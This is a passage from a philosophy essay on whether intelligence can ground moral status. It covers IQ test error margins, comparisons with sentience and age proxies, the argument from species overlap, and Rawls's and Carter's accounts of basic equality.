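A wide protective margin, set by weighing the harm of each kind of mistake, would prevent many of the remaining mistakes. With an SEM of 3 and a working cut-off of 33, a man whose true score was exactly 40 would have only about a 1 per cent chance of exclusion. But on a perfect bell curve, only about one in eight people who score below 40 also score below 33. The other seven would keep their standing, although most of them should not have it under the theory behind the rule.

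Officials also have to respect a test's margin of error, and the Alberta Eugenics Board did not even insist on a test. The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1999) that even if people had to have a sense of justice to be owed justice, it would be unwise to withhold justice from anyone for lacking one, because the risk to just institutions would be too great.

### Better tests and rough proxies

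Psychologists may one day build much more accurate tests. With an SEM of 1 point, an official who needed 99 per cent confidence could exclude people who scored 37 or less. Anyone who opposes the rule only because today's tests are unreliable would then have to accept those exclusions. In *All Animals Are Equal*, the philosopher Peter Singer similarly warns people who believe in equality not to tie it to a particular scientific result, such as a finding that the sexes have the same abilities.

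The prospect of better tests does not justify using the present ones. If a government waits for better ones, nobody loses standing in the meantime. Even a very precise test would not settle whether its score measures what matters morally.

Laws already rely on rough proxies for mental ability, especially age. Legislatures set the voting age at 18 knowing that some 16-year-olds understand politics better than many adults, and few people call this a grave injustice. If a proxy as crude as age is acceptable, it may seem odd to reject a test that measures ability directly.

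However, a voting age that wrongly excludes a capable person does much less harm than an IQ rule that does the same. A capable 16-year-old waits two years for one right and keeps all her others, while someone who fails an IQ rule may lose every claim for life. Age limits also apply to everyone in turn, and a clerk can check age with a birth certificate. A legislature has to draw some line for voting, because babies cannot vote, but it can recognise every human being as a holder of rights without an intelligence threshold.

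### Whether sentience is easier to measure

The most serious reply is that rival criteria may be harder to apply. Many philosophers base moral status on sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain. No instrument detects feelings directly, so scientists infer them from behaviour and the nervous system, and they have made terrible mistakes. Into the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that babies could feel pain. If unreliable measurement rules out intelligence as a criterion, it seems to rule out sentience too.

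Sentience has a practical advantage if any amount of it is enough for standing. Nearly all humans, and probably all other mammals, then clearly qualify, and nobody has to decide whether one person is more sentient than another. In doubtful cases, like insects or patients who seem to be unconscious, people can often take simple precautions, such as giving an anaesthetic. A rule that gave more status to more sentient beings would lose this advantage, because it would need a ranking.

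Someone who defends intelligence as the basis for standing can take the same precaution and protect every being that might be intelligent enough. They could also lower the line until almost everyone was clearly above it. The rule would then wrongly exclude fewer beings, but it would also be much less of a hierarchy.

Views based on sentience still require difficult comparisons. People who give equal weight to equal interests need to know how strong each interest is. Arneson asks how anyone could compare a dog's interest in sniffing with a child's interest in jigsaw puzzles. A mistake about the strength of an interest is usually less drastic than a mistake about standing, because if the dog's interest gets too little weight in one decision, it still counts in the next.

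However, ease of measurement cannot be the main reason for choosing a criterion. A genetic test can identify a member of the human species far more reliably than an IQ test can measure intelligence. Whether someone was born in a leap year is even easier to find out, and *Practical Ethics* (Singer, 2011) uses that example to show how arbitrary it is to give a person's pain less weight because of race. Unreliability can count against a criterion only after someone has shown that the property matters.

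### If the measure were perfect

Singer imagines a society that classifies people by intelligence tests. Those who score above 125 may own slaves, those between 100 and 125 are free but may not own slaves, and those below 100 are slaves. If scores follow a bell curve, about 5 per cent of people would be owners and half would be slaves.

Suppose a society enslaves everyone who scores below 100 on an intelligence test, and the test is excellent, with a reliability of 0.96. About one slave in sixteen would have a true score above 100 and so be enslaved by mistake. The test's unreliability is a reason to object to that person's enslavement, but not to the enslavement of the other fifteen. A perfect test would eliminate the mistakes, and almost everyone would still find the society abhorrent.

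Singer rejects this society because he thinks equality is a moral principle about how to treat people, not a claim that they have equal abilities. His principle of equal consideration of interests requires giving the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. Intelligence has nothing to do with many of the most important interests, such as avoiding pain, having food and shelter, caring for one's children and living without needless interference. Slavery harms these interests far more than it benefits the owners.

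Equal consideration does not always mean equal treatment. After an earthquake, a rescuer with two doses of morphine might give both to a woman with a crushed leg and none to a man with a slight wound. Intelligence can also affect which interests someone has. A mathematically gifted child may benefit from advanced lessons that would be pointless or harmful for another child.

Thomas Jefferson separated ability from rights long before intelligence tests existed. In the 1780s he published doubts about the intellectual ability of Black people. The French bishop Henri Grégoire later sent him a book about the writings of Black authors. In his reply of February 1809, quoted in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, Jefferson described his doubts as hesitant and based on limited observation. He added that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He wrote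 that Isaac Newton had a better mind than other people but was not therefore the lord of their persons or property.

Jefferson had not given up his doubts. In October he complained to the poet Joel Barlow about Grégoire's "credulity" in gathering stories of Black achievement (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow, 8 Oct. 1809*). He also held more than 600 people in slavery over his lifetime, although his own principle condemned it. The principle is useful because people who disagree about a group's abilities can still accept it.

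His example is a stronger objection to ranking people by intelligence than to setting a threshold for standing. Newton and a farm labourer can both reason, make plans and keep promises, so a defender of a low threshold can agree that neither may own the other. To reject the threshold as well, someone has to explain why a person who cannot do these things still has standing.

Defenders of hierarchy can reply to Singer with a case about animals. Arneson notes that on Singer's view, someone who must choose between giving a child a painful toothache and giving a young rat a slightly worse one should presumably spare the rat. Most people would spare the child. Kagan thinks judgements about a certain type of thought experiment support his hierarchy, but Lloyd (2021) disputes this in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*. Many people may also find it hard to imagine that the rat's pain is really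 as bad as the child's, or may be thinking of the child's parents and future.

Intelligence can also become relevant again under Singer's own principle. Arneson points out that if complex interests count for more, a creative genius may have weightier interests than an ordinary person, just as a human may have weightier interests than a baboon. This depends on what makes a life go well. The genius has no special claim if only pleasure matters, but may have a very large one if great intellectual achievements matter most.

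Ball and Sachs, in *Scepticism about moral superiority*, question whether superior intelligence could make humans morally superior. They find the notion of moral superiority dubious, and think that the obvious ways to restate the argument commit the naturalistic fallacy, which is roughly the mistake of deriving a value from a fact alone. A defender of hierarchy can add a moral premise, such as "more rational beings matter more", but even a perfect intelligence test would not help decide whether that premise is true.

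### The overlap between humans and animals

A perfect measure that worked across species would also create a problem for anyone who wants to rank all humans above all animals, because some animals would score higher than some humans. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, wrote that an adult horse or dog is far more rational than a month-old baby. Horta (2010), in *El fracaso de las respuestas al argumento de la superposición de especies*, states more generally that, apart from definitions that simply mention being human, no verifiable criterion is met by all humans and only by humans.

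Philosophers often call this the argument from marginal cases, a name that Horta thinks encourages misunderstandings. Anyone who accepts the argument must deny full status to some humans, grant it to some animals, or give up the criterion. The argument does not by itself show that animals are equal to humans.

Arneson argues that doubts about measurement would not save the claim that humans are superior. Fair cross-species tests do not exist, so a sceptic might deny that anyone can know whether a dog is more rational than a baby. But if the abilities of humans and dogs cannot be compared, human abilities are different, not greater. If rough comparisons are good enough to show that people are cleverer than lizards, they also show that some animals are cleverer than some people. Poor measurement therefore weakens the case for ranking species at least as much as it weakens the overlap argument.

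In *Challenges to Human Equality*, McMahan (2008) says that people who believe all humans are equal and above animals have two tasks. They must find a morally important difference between all humans and all animals, and explain why humans are equals even though they have the relevant capacities to different degrees. He thinks the first task is impossible because any threshold of mental capacity will leave some humans below it and may place some animals above it.

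Rahul Kumar, whom McMahan is answering, suggests that all humans share a nature directed towards rational self-government, even if a disability prevents some of them from becoming capable of it. McMahan accepts that this idea is attractive because it would protect babies and people with profound disabilities, but he doubts that everyone has such a nature in a morally relevant sense. If a child's brain has grown abnormally, her genes cannot rebuild it, so they have lost any tendency they had to produce a rational adult. If the genes themselves were defective, they may never have had that tendency.

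Others appeal to relationships. Francis and Norman (1978), in *Some animals are more equal than others*, reject Singer's parallel between animal liberation and human liberation movements, and stress the social ties between humans. Horta argues in *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap* that the overlap argument applies to relationships too. For example, a family dog may have closer ties to people than an abandoned man with a severe disability has to anyone.

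Membership in the human species avoids the overlap, since all humans have it and no other animals do. Arneson doubts that it matters in itself. If intelligent aliens landed on Earth, their species would be no excuse for mistreating them. Robert Nozick suggested that members of each species may favour their own, as parents favour their children. But this would normally only permit humans to favour one another, and protecting every human requires a duty to do so. Arneson imagines a Martian who would rather save ten ordinary humans than one Martian with dementia, and it is hard to believe that morality forbids this choice.

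### Equality above a minimum

Rawls tries to explain how people with different abilities can be equals by comparing them to the points inside a circle. Some points are closer to the centre than others, but all are equally inside. He calls being inside the circle a range property, because everything within a certain range has it equally. A driving licence works similarly. Someone who barely passed the test may drive on the same roads as someone who made no mistakes.

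Rawls's proposed range property is moral personality, the capacity to have a plan for one's life and a sense of justice. He sets the minimum low and counts potential, so babies qualify. Anyone who reaches the minimum has the full protection of justice, and a greater capacity brings no extra basic rights. Officials therefore don't have to rank the people who meet the minimum. Rawls also thinks officials will rarely go wrong if they assume that everyone meets it.

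Arneson agrees that these capacities are relevant but sees no good reason to ignore differences above the minimum. Suppose someone claimed that height gives people moral status, and that everyone over six feet has the same high status. If height matters so much, people who are seven feet tall should presumably have a higher status. The sense of justice also varies from person to person, and Rawls does not say how much is enough. A wide grey area around the minimum would avoid a sudden jump in status, but it would not explain why differences above it don't count.

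Philosophers have also looked for a capacity that people either have or lack, such as the ability to choose a goal. Arneson imagines a creature that chooses a goal three times in its life, ten years apart, and always chooses lunch. It has the ability, but few people would call it a person. Personhood seems to depend on choosing sensibly among complicated options, and some people do that better than others.

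Rawls has a partial answer. He thinks that differences in ability threaten equal rights mainly in theories that aim to maximise something, such as total welfare, because a more capable person might contribute more if she had more rights. His own theory depends on reciprocity, and anyone who can treat others justly has a claim to justice in return. This gives a reason to require only a minimum capacity for justice, just as road safety gives a reason to license every competent driver. The argument is less convincing if some people's sense of justice is much weaker than others', because they can return much less. Kirby (2024) argues in *The Problem of Basic Equality* that the whole approach must fail, because its supporters have confused two ways of turning a graded property into an all-or-nothing one.

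The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks that once someone reaches the minimum, others should respect her by not looking any further into her basic abilities. He calls this "opacity respect", because it treats people as if their inner capacities were hidden. For example, an official might register a voter without asking how well she reasons, even if he had a perfect test. Unlike the argument from unreliability, this objection to testing would still apply however much the tests improved.

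In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) defends the idea without denying that people differ above the minimum. He argues that societies create moral and political status and should base it on whether someone reaches the minimum, not on how far above it they are. Those who believe in natural moral status will find this unsatisfying, because it explains why people should act as if they were equals but not why they are equals. Carter would probably reply that there is no further fact about status for a society to get wrong.

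Christopher Nathan objected that opacity respect would rule out ordinary judgements of ability, such as a teacher's marks or an employer's choice of an accountant. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, replies by distinguishing two versions. In the first, only the state and citizens owe each other opacity respect. In the second, individuals must ignore differences in one another's basic capacities as agents, and the state must also ignore differences in some other abilities. An employer could then test an applicant's bookkeeping but could not treat her as a lesser person if she failed.

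Rawls and Carter both still need some measurement, because someone has to decide who reaches the minimum before differences above it can be ignored. A rule about people above the minimum also doesn't protect anyone who falls below it. Rawls admits that those who permanently lack moral personality "may present a difficulty", and he leaves open whether the capacity for it is necessary for being owed justice or only sufficient. A woman with a profound disability may never make a life plan or understand a promise, but she can still suffer if a carer leaves her hungry. Rawls thinks people have duties of compassion towards animals because animals can feel pain, so he could hardly deny that people owe her the same duties. Singer would go further and give her hunger the same weight as anyone else's.
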